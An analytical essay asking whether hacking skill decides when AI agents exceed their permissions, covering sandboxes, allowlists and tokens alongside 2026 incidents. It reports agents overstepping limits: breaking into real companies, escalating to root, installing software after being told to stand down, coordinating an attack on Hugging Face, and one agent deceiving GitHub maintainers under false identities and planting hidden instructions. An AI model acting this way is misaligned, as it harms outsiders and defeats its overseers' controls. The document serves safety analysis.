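# Hacking skill and whether long-running AI agents can exceed their permissions

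## How an AI agent's access is limited

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and chooses its own next steps towards a task. Companies now let agents work for hours or days on programming and research, with access to only some files, networks and accounts. Incidents in 2026, including a July intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, made it a practical question whether agents can get past those limits and how much that depends on their skill at hacking (finding flaws in software, exploiting them and obtaining passwords or keys).

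An agent can exceed a limit either by defeating a working control or by doing something that no control covered. The two cases look much alike from the outside, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of the controls.

### Agents and unattended runs

A chatbot produces one reply to one message, whereas an agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task, plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle and ranks AI systems on five levels of autonomy. A level 0 system returns a fixed output for a fixed input. A level 3 system plans and acts with little oversight. A level 4 system also learns continuously, and the survey rates it as very high risk and hard to audit.

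An agent's harness is the software, instructions and tools around its model. The model only produces text. The harness finds the commands in that text and runs them, so nearly every enforceable limit on an agent is in the harness or the systems it runs on.

Coding agents commonly ask a person before they act. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how constant prompts slow the work down and how people who approve actions all day stop checking them closely. In an unattended run, nobody approves each action. The operator writes the task and sets the limits beforehand, then returns hours or days later to a result.

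This is already an ordinary way to work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. A Russian news summary of that post, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from half a workday, and that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. That is about 46 hours of agent work a day for each researcher, far more than one person could watch.

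The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR publishes. It is based on how long a skilled human would need for the task, not how long the agent runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes a task that would take a skilled human ten hours about half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the standard method for measuring an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour task may take an agent much less than ten hours. An agent can also run for days without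 doing a long task in this sense, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 50% describes tasks of a given length overall, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

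Time-horizon estimates are rough for long tasks. In January METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in a suite of 228, and had measured human times for five of them. By May it was warning that the suite's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the model abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even so, a task of a day or more involves long chains of dependent steps, and an agent working on one will run into far more blocked connections and missing files than on a five-minute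 job, often with nobody around to ask.

### The controls around an agent

A small company might leave a coding agent running overnight to repair a failing test suite. The company wants the agent to be able to install packages, which are ready-made bundles of code downloaded from a public registry, but not to browse the web. Several kinds of control could enforce these limits.

The oldest way to limit a program's access is the user account. An operating system runs every program under an account and records which accounts may read, change or run each file. The company could give the agent a separate account that can write only to the project folder. But a coding agent often runs under the developer's account and can open anything the developer can.

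A sandbox further limits an agent's access by running its code in an isolated environment, usually a container or a virtual machine. Programs in a container have their own files and processes but share the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware, so the agent shares less with the host.

Claude Code has a lighter sandbox built from operating system features. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands inside it can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user denies access to those files. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself more permissions. It covers shell commands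 and the programs they start, but not the agent's built-in file and web tools. Anthropic tells users to run the whole agent inside a container or a similar wrapper if they want the same boundary to cover those tools.

The next limit is the network allowlist, a list of the servers the agent may contact. For the overnight agent, it would have one entry, the package registry. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested server against the list. By default, the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check where a connection goes but not what is sent over it. Anthropic argues that file and network limits only work together, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network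 access.

Tokens limit what the agent can do on other people's systems. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service instead of a password, and its scope is the set of actions the service will accept from whoever holds it. The overnight agent might have a token that lets it download the company's private packages but not publish new ones. The cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real credentials for the code-hosting site outside the sandbox and gives the agent a restricted credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user chose, and then attaches the real token.

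The last kind of limit is written instructions: the task description, the operator's standing orders, and files with names like AGENTS.md that the harness loads into the model's context. If the model misreads or disregards an instruction, nothing else in the system stops the action. The files can also change. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep such files between sessions, and describes how hostile text in an email or a web page can lead an agent to write new orders into its own instructions. The harness then reloads the altered file in later sessions and gives it the same authority as the operator's own words.

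Permission rules fall between instructions and sandboxes. Before running a command, the harness checks it against a list or asks a second model to judge it. Anthropic explains that these rules apply to the text of a command before it runs, whereas in a sandbox the operating system restricts the running process, so the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

### What the operator meant, wrote and enforced

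The overnight agent therefore has three sets of limits. The granted permission is what the operator meant to allow, which here is installing packages but not browsing the web. The instruction is what the operator wrote, such as "Install any packages you need. Do not browse the web." The technical reach is what the accounts, sandbox, proxy and tokens let the agent do. Any two of these can differ, though operators tend to assume that all three match.

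Suppose an operator tells an agent to install "any packages you need", meaning packages from the public registry. Many packages exist only on code-hosting sites, and an agent that fetches one from there follows the instruction but goes beyond what the operator intended. Written instructions can also allow less than the operator intends. If a colleague adds a company-wide rule to the instruction file that forbids all internet use, the file now bans the package installs that the operator wants.

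An agent can also be given an instruction that no technical control enforces. Claude Code's allowlist of servers applies to shell commands, while its separate tool for fetching web pages follows its own permission rules. If an operator tells the agent not to browse and sets up the allowlist but leaves the fetch tool available, the agent can still browse. Technical limits can also block actions that the instructions allow. Some network programs ignore the proxy settings and cannot connect even to a server on the allowlist, so a permitted install may fail.

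The most important gap for security is between the access an operator means to grant and the access the agent actually has, and it often goes unnoticed. An operator may add a package server to the proxy's allowlist intending to permit only package downloads, but the proxy then allows any connection to that server. Permission to install packages also lets the agent run strangers' code inside the sandbox, because packages contain code and many installers run a package's setup script immediately.

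Default settings widen the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it can do. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and if a component it needs is missing, commands run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. Operators may be tempted to use a mode that skips permission prompts when nobody is there to answer them. In that mode, the retry goes ahead without approval, and sandboxed commands can reach servers that are not on the allowlist. Anthropic documents these behaviors and provides stricter settings that prevent each one. An operator who does not know about those settings has an agent that can do more than it was permitted to, even though all the software is working as designed.

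An agent exceeds its permissions when it does something it was not authorized to do. It needs hacking skill for this only when its existing access does not technically allow the action and it has to gain more access.

### The vocabulary of hacking

If the operator has followed the documentation, the web tool is off, the sandbox is strict, and the allowlist has its one entry. The overnight agent would then have to break through or bypass a working control to read a web page.

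An agent might look for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the system should prevent. For example, a proxy might misread certain malformed server names and allow connections it should block. An exploit is the working code or input that uses such a flaw to gain access, here a request written so that the proxy misreads it. Finding a flaw and producing an exploit for it are separate steps, and many flaws never get a working exploit.

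If the proxy's maker does not know about the flaw when the agent exploits it, the flaw is a zero-day. If the maker has published the flaw and a fix, but the company hasn't installed the fix, it is a known vulnerability. Known vulnerabilities are easier to exploit because the attacker starts with a description of where the weakness is.

The agent might get past its limits without a flaw in the proxy if it finds a credential, which is a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of permission to enter. For example, the developer's key to the company's build server may be stored in a file that the agent can read, and the server will accept that key from anyone who presents it.

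Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than one started with. The overnight agent starts with an account that can write to one folder. With administrator rights, called root on Unix-like systems, it could add any site to the proxy's allowlist. Lateral movement means using access to one machine or account to reach others. If the agent logs in to the build server with the developer's key, and that server has an open internet connection, it can browse from there without breaking out of the first machine's sandbox.

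Much of the evidence on how well models do these things comes from capture the flag exercises (CTFs), in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An examiner could make a CTF out of the overnight agent's situation by placing a flag on a server that is not on the allowlist, planting a flaw in the proxy, and checking whether the agent returns the text. In that exercise, the agent would be told to break in, and the examiner would have made sure that it was possible.

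## What it would mean for hacking skill to be the deciding factor

Retrieving the flag in a test like that shows that an agent can break a control when asked to. The broader claim that hacking skill decides whether agents exceed their permissions can mean several things, and the incidents of 2026 already refute some of them.

A crossing is any action that an agent's operator did not authorize. An agent can become technically able to do more because the model gets better at hacking or because somebody gives it too much access. Neither change expands what the operator has authorized it to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also makes this point.

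### Three versions of the claim

The strictest version of the claim is that no agent exceeds its permissions without hacking skill. One confirmed case of an agent doing so without breaking through any security would refute it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes something close to such a case. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached the internet from environments that were supposed to have no connection, then got into the systems of three outside organizations. Reaching the internet took no hacking skill because the connection was open by mistake, but getting into the organizations' systems took some basic hacking, such as exploiting weak passwords.

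An agent can cross a boundary without exploiting a flaw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a series of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect goes beyond what the operator intended. For example, an agent authorized to read customer records and post to a public issue tracker could publish those records.

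A defender of the claim could narrow it to cases where every control works and the agent can't reach a usable credential. The narrower claim is nearly true by definition, because the agent could then exceed its permissions only by hacking. It leaves open how often operators' systems meet those conditions.

The claim could instead be that skill is sufficient, so that any agent good enough at hacking will sooner or later exceed its permissions. Skilled agents that could have exceeded their permissions but did not would refute it. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's account of the July intrusion, includes evidence of this kind. Models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. Better instructions presumably did not make the models worse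 at hacking. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the improvised message board where the attack developed and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the rest may never have found the board, so the figures show little about restraint, but they do show that being an instance of a skilled model was not enough to bring an agent into the attack.

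Hacking skill would be a gating capability if agents almost never exceeded their permissions without it and became likely to do so as their skill grew. The evidence above rules that out in general, but it could still be true in a well-secured environment.

For someone deciding what to fix, the most useful version of the claim is that hacking skill is the factor whose growth now raises the risk most. This version allows that permissions and willingness matter too. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the view of security entrepreneur Joshua Saxe that labs had run such tests for years, but the models' capability had changed. According to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

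An experimenter could refute this version by giving agents of increasing skill the same permissions, instructions and time, and finding that they exceeded their permissions at nearly the same rate. Showing that a realistic change in some other factor affected the rate more than skill did would also refute it. The 2026 incidents cannot confirm or refute it, because the models, harnesses and environments all differed.

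### A model with three routes

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the version about growth can be true in one environment and false in another. Suppose the overnight agent has three possible routes to a website that is not on its allowlist: a path that nobody closed, a credential for a machine with internet access, or an exploit against the proxy. For each route, o is the chance that it exists, a is the chance that the agent tries it if it exists, and s is the chance that the try succeeds. The chance of a crossing by that route is o × a × s.

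| Route | Exists (o) | Agent tries it (a) | Try succeeds (s) | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35% |
| Found credential | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Exploit | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that the agent crosses by at least one of them is 1 minus the chance that all three fail:

P = 1 − (1 − o₁a₁s₁)(1 − o₂a₂s₂)(1 − o₃a₃s₃)

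With these numbers, P is about 3.0%. If 90% of the agent's exploit attempts succeeded instead of 10%, P would rise only to about 3.8%. Halving the chance that each of the two easier routes exists would have a larger effect, lowering P from 3.0% to about 1.6%.

If the operator closes the first two routes completely, the same improvement in exploits raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.9%, a ninefold rise. The improvement adds about 0.8 percentage points in both environments. In the loosely configured one, it adds them to a 3% risk that has almost nothing to do with exploits, whereas in the tight one they make up most of the remaining risk. So skill decides the outcome only where the easier routes are closed. The remaining risk still matters because companies run many tasks. Over 100 independent tasks in the tight environment, the chance of at least one crossing rises from about 10% to about 60%.

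Birnbaum's measure is a standard way for reliability engineers to find which part of a system matters most. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains it as the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes with the reliability of one component while all the others stay constant. The same calculation for the route model gives about 0.010 for success with exploits and 0.020 for success with found credentials, so a small increase in success with credentials adds twice as much risk as an equal increase with exploits.

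Birnbaum's measure leaves out how far each factor is likely to move. Success with credentials is already 0.8, so even a rise to 1 would add only 0.4 percentage points to the risk. Success with exploits starts at 0.1 and has much more room to grow. Estimating how growth in skill affects the risk therefore requires both the sensitivity and the likely change.

### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation other than hacking skill is that people configured the agents' access badly. Anthropic's incidents are the strongest evidence for this. The company later found a fourth and, after assessing all four, concluded that none would have occurred if the isolation from the internet had worked as intended. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes a similar failure at Google, where Gemini got into three real organizations during a test with an unintended internet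 connection, using a guessed password once and publicly exposed credentials twice.

Bad settings explain less of what happened at OpenAI. Its agents had no direct internet connection and escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the server that supplied their software packages. This incident is also the strongest evidence that hacking skill is the deciding factor, since a willing and patient agent that couldn't find or use such a flaw would probably have stayed inside. Accidental internet access doesn't explain every incident involving Claude either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

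Others think willingness matters more. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer Claude models did so in roughly 30%. Skill is hard to credit for that drop unless the newer models are worse hackers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognized that it was out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. Anthropic's own explanation also shifted toward willingness. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later assessment kept the misconfiguration as a cause but added two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

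The best evidence that persistence mattered comes from OpenAI's data. The model behind most of the intrusion was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in many attempts. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. Anthropic's incidents also came from long runs, of between 10 and 34 hours. However, the comparison between OpenAI's two models doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because OpenAI had also trained the persistent model to collaborate with other agents, and collaboration was central to the attack.

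Persistence is also hard to separate from skill in the results. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts, the same rise in s that better hacking produced in the route model. On May 8 an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get internet access through the package server. By May 26 other agents had succeeded with the same class of flaw, partly by using notes that agents had left for one another. It is unclear whether any single agent had become more skilled in those 18 days.

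These explanations can all be correct for the same incident. If an agent exceeded its permissions only because it had an impossible task, could reach a server with an unknown flaw, and was able and willing to exploit that flaw, then removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the incident. Bad settings and hacking skill can therefore both have been necessary. Raftari concludes that no single capability explains the OpenAI incident and points to the combination of shell access, shared credentials, reachable services and large reasoning budgets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise divides its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

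### When the routes are not independent

The route model assumes that the routes are independent, which matters little when the chances on each route are fixed. The total is 3.03% under independence. It would be 3.05% if the three kinds of crossing never happened in the same run, and 1.6% if they overlapped as much as possible.

The more serious problem is that skill also changes the other numbers in the table. An agent cannot try a route it has not noticed, so a better hacker will have a higher *a* on several routes. It may also be more inclined to try an exploit that is likely to work. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that act against their operators' wishes, bases opportunity on the actions available to an agent given its capabilities and deployment, so skill affects *o* as well. Suppose the improved agent tries a found credential 15% of the time instead of 10%, and an exploit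 6% of the time instead of 2%. The total risk is then about 6.3%, compared with 3.8% when only exploit success improved.

Hacking skill can also lower the risk. OpenAI's agents went out of bounds mostly on tasks that no model had solved. An agent that can do the work by the intended method has less reason to look for another, so better hacking skill could reduce attempts to exceed permissions on a test of solvable hacking tasks. It would not help with an impossible task, or with a blocked download on an ordinary programming job.

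*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent's skill affects several of the steps leading to an incident. Five events must occur in sequence: the agent chooses a forbidden shortcut, escapes containment, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. Of all the inputs, the agent's capability had the strongest correlation with simulated incidents, at 0.088, followed by weak monitoring at 0.034. Strengthening all the controls together cut the incident rate from 2.5% to 0.3%.

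That ranking is weak evidence that skill matters most in real systems. The inputs are assumptions, and the simulation uses capability to set the chances of four of the five events, while weak isolation affects only one. The simulation also requires every event in the chain to happen, whereas the route model allows alternatives, so an agent that is bad at one thing may still get out another way.

Real attacks mix the two structures. OpenAI's agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws to get into Hugging Face, so a success on one route became a step on another. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analyzes a different threat, in which hidden malicious instructions can spread through a group of agents by three routes that share several conditions. A defender can stop every route by reliably blocking one shared condition,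 or else has to block a set of conditions that together cover all the routes. Matsuoka also warns that the chance of each step may change when steps are combined. In the route model, every route requires the agent to try something, but skill with exploits matters directly on only one. Reliably preventing attempts, if that were possible, would therefore protect more than limiting exploit skill.

An agent's chance of exceeding its permissions can also depend on what other agents have found. On July 11, about 20% of the agents on OpenAI's message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. After one agent confirmed a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, the share rose to over 90%, according to Wijk and colleagues. The discovery took considerable skill, but the agents that joined later could copy a working method and use credentials that others had already found.

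## Crossing a limit without breaking a control

Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, agents exceeded their limits several times in 2026 without needing a new method of attack. Some used a network connection that should have been closed. Others had more permissions than their tasks required, or had operators who never specified which systems they were allowed to access. One agent tried to persuade a person to let its code through.

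### Test environments with an open connection

Anthropic started checking its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 runs. All six were CTFs from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

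That search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

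In each incident the model crossed two boundaries, first out of the test environment and then into systems that belonged to someone else.

| Model | How it got online | How it got into outside systems | What it did there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Direct connection from its container | Simple flaws in a real company's systems | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data; at least one run deleted a user account |
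| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials it found in the exercise | A malicious software package that a security vendor's scanner installed | Used leaked credentials to open the vendor's live database |
| Internal research model | Through the exercise's target machines, which were online | Credentials on an exposed debug page; SQL injection | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script, then stopped |
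| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Same path as the research model | An accessible machine with a password in a file | Gained administrator access, changed settings, read one person's details |

None of the models exploited a software flaw to get online. Opus 4.7's container had internet access. The other models had to do slightly more. Mythos 5 used credentials it had picked up within its first 30 actions, and the research model sent its traffic through machines it was supposed to attack. In July Anthropic described the way out as an open path. That is fair in that no model had to break anything, but finding a credential and relaying traffic through another machine are hacking skills that a CTF tests.

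Models from two other developers got online in the same way. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into an outside service during a test. In a statement quoted by Griffin and Metz (2026) in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Meta blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model then exploited a vulnerability in the service. Irregular told Griffin and Metz that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, and that the case involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. Meta did not name the model, but the news site The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

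In a letter to Meta (2026), Senator Blunt Rochester's office refers to the "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access" at several companies. That wording fits OpenAI's agents, which broke out, better than Meta's model, which already had a connection. The office also asks Meta what instructions the model had and whether its task was solvable. Meta's short statement did not include those details, which would help to show how much extra effort the model had to make to cross the limit.

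OpenAI disclosed a similar case on August 4. According to Matsuoka, a test at Irregular had an unintended internet connection, the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real site and used credentials it found there. A person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that Claude had gone wrong in the same evaluation. If so, models from two developers made much the same mistake in the same exercise, which suggests that the exercise itself was a large part of the cause.

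### What it took to enter outside companies

Getting into other organizations' systems took only a little more skill than getting online. Besides weak passwords, Anthropic lists web addresses that answered requests without a login, a diagnostic page that exposed credentials, and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a program expects ordinary text. Claude did not find or use any complex vulnerability.

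In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. About 25 actions later it was downloading the email addresses of the real company's users, so the real company was evidently much easier to break into than the exercise. The model then read the users' data and chat histories, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

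Mythos 5 spent most of its effort on something that hardly counts as hacking. It had read a document in the exercise that said an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered a package with that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to register the name itself, put malicious code in the package and wait for the employee's machine to install it. This might have been the intended solution if the registry had been simulated.

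Mythos 5 made the plan in fewer than 70 actions but took more than 1,300 to carry it out, because PyPI required an account, the account required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. The model searched for a free phone number and for money to pay for one, but found neither. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it went up. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials when it installed the package, and the model used them.

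Writing a package that collects credentials takes some hacking skill. But a person with the same skill and less patience would have given up at the phone number, and the code gave access to the vendor's systems only because the vendor's own scanner ran it.

### Scope that nobody stated

Anthropic's prompts gave Claude a target machine and a flag to retrieve, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. They stated that Claude had no internet access but did not forbid using the internet, so they gave no rule for what to do if the model found that it was online after all.

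Opus 4.7 filled this gap by assuming that the website was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the names matched. It did so even after acknowledging in its reasoning that the site was real. It hardly ever asked whether anyone had given permission. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of which systems were in scope would likely have kept Claude off the internet. In later reruns, an operator's note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real site at all.

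Going online still crossed a limit, because Anthropic had not meant to allow it. But an agent told to stay on three named machines can leave them only by disregarding that instruction, whereas an agent given only a goal and a working internet connection can exceed its permission while following every instruction it has.

The early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine, which left the exercise impossible to solve. The model recognized this and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. Seven more attempts to give up also failed. It tried other ways to reach the target within the exercise, and then found the path to the internet. Anthropic is less worried about this model than about the others, largely because it tried to quit. However, the model still entered a stranger's computer,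 and its reasoning only briefly considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the exercise.

### Rights wider than the task needed

Two further cases came from outside hacking exercises. OpenAI described a training run in which an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site. Under its instructions, the post's updated time "must read" a particular value, but the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment for another way and found that its browser was running with root privileges, which posting messages does not require. It used the browser to overwrite the system's list of who may act as administrator, gave itself root access, and changed the time by accessing a running process.

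Whoever set up the environment had already given the browser full control of the machine, so the agent did not need a software flaw. It still had to know what root rights allow and which file to change. A system administrator would know both, and so would anyone who has practiced privilege escalation in a CTF, so it is hard to say whether the agent used hacking skill or general competence with computers. The agent received a reward for finishing the task. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs for the model that later drove the Hugging Face intrusion.

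Shared access can have a similar effect. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package server so they could download software. The agents used that credential, without any exploit, to build a message board, where they later planned attacks.

The other case happened in daily work at a university lab. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs it from system logs and messages. The lab ran six agents. The main one, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted command-line access, and another, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work. The main agent recommended immediately installing a new developer tool. The reviewing agent objected, the researcher in charge agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged a message to stand down.

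Six hours later, the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked whether there were any insights that day. The agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", meaning roughly "go on". The agent wrote that it would install the tool with the researcher's approval, and began installing it in the same turn.

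It then escalated step by step as each attempt ran into trouble:

1. The first installation stopped at a question that expected a human answer.
2. The agent ran it again with the question switched off. This added 107 components and overwrote a registry, so that the 17 skills the agent already had dropped out of it.
3. It installed a package for the whole system, where the earlier attempts had affected only the project.
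4. It tried to set up a login for the new tool, which failed.
5. It tried an administrator command, and the operating system refused.

This took about twelve minutes. The researcher then noticed, asked the agent what it was installing and told it to stop, which it did. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package 18 hours later but missed the rest of the damage, which a forensic review found days afterwards.

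Nobody attacked this agent, and it exploited no vulnerability. Its instructions told it to ask first about anything uncertain but also to be resourceful before asking, and no rule covered software installation. The decision to stand down existed only as a message, with no control to enforce it. The one enforced limit the agent met, on administrator rights, held. Because the researcher stepped in then, the case can't show whether the agent would have looked for a way around that limit.

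Cuadros and Maiga are cautious about the cause, because a single case can't separate the effect of the thread from that of the ambiguous reply or the conflicting instructions. Getting the tool was already a goal for the agent before the thread arrived, and the agent had worked for about two weeks with the same access without doing anything comparable. The uncertainty matters less for the question of hacking skill, because none of the possible causes involves it.

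### Persuading a person

Some limits work by requiring a person's approval. An agent can get past such a limit by deceiving that person, as one tried to do during a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

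In that effort, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces the sequence of events from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for words connected with its exercise, found a project it apparently mistook for part of the task, and proposed a change to the project's code. Anyone may propose a change to a public project, so the agent did not need to exploit a flaw in GitHub, but a maintainer had to approve the change.

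To get it, the agent researched the maintainers, invented identities and emailed both of them under false names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a seemingly independent review, timed so that the two accounts would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. The whole sequence took about 34 hours, and AISI found that it caused no real-world harm.

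The Record, a cybersecurity news site, contrasts the case with those at OpenAI and Anthropic because the agent's main strategy was social rather than technical. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

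The agent also used some technical means. It used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, which set off AISI's alarm. It also wrote a bug report with hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. A user who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The deception was meant to get a maintainer to accept the change, but the agent would have gained nothing from that without the hacking skill to write malicious code that worked.

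AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its scope. That explains only part of the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Willison is not surprised that agents with open internet access and no misuse filters started attacking real targets.

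The attempt to persuade the maintainer failed, but one refusal is very weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. An agent could also become more persuasive without becoming better at finding software flaws. In the route model, persuasion would be a fourth route with its own chance of success, and CTF scores would give almost no information about that chance.

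Security professionals count social engineering as a hacking technique. If hacking skill includes social engineering, the claim that hacking skill decides the outcome would cover AISI's case, but it would no longer be about the technical skill that developers measure when they report how good a model is at hacking.

### Whether these crossings needed hacking skill

The university lab's agent shows that an agent can exceed its permissions without hacking skill. It used ordinary installation tools, on a machine it already worked on, to do something it had acknowledged it should not do. AISI's agent also exceeded its scope as soon as it sent malicious code to a stranger's project, whatever the maintainer decided afterwards.

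A defender of the claim can reply that these crossings matter less than break-ins, and that the break-ins required hacking. This is largely right for the Anthropic and Meta incidents. A model that could not exploit a weak password or an injection flaw might have reached the open internet and done little there. Anyone who cares mainly about harm to outsiders has good reason to treat some hacking skill as necessary in those cases.

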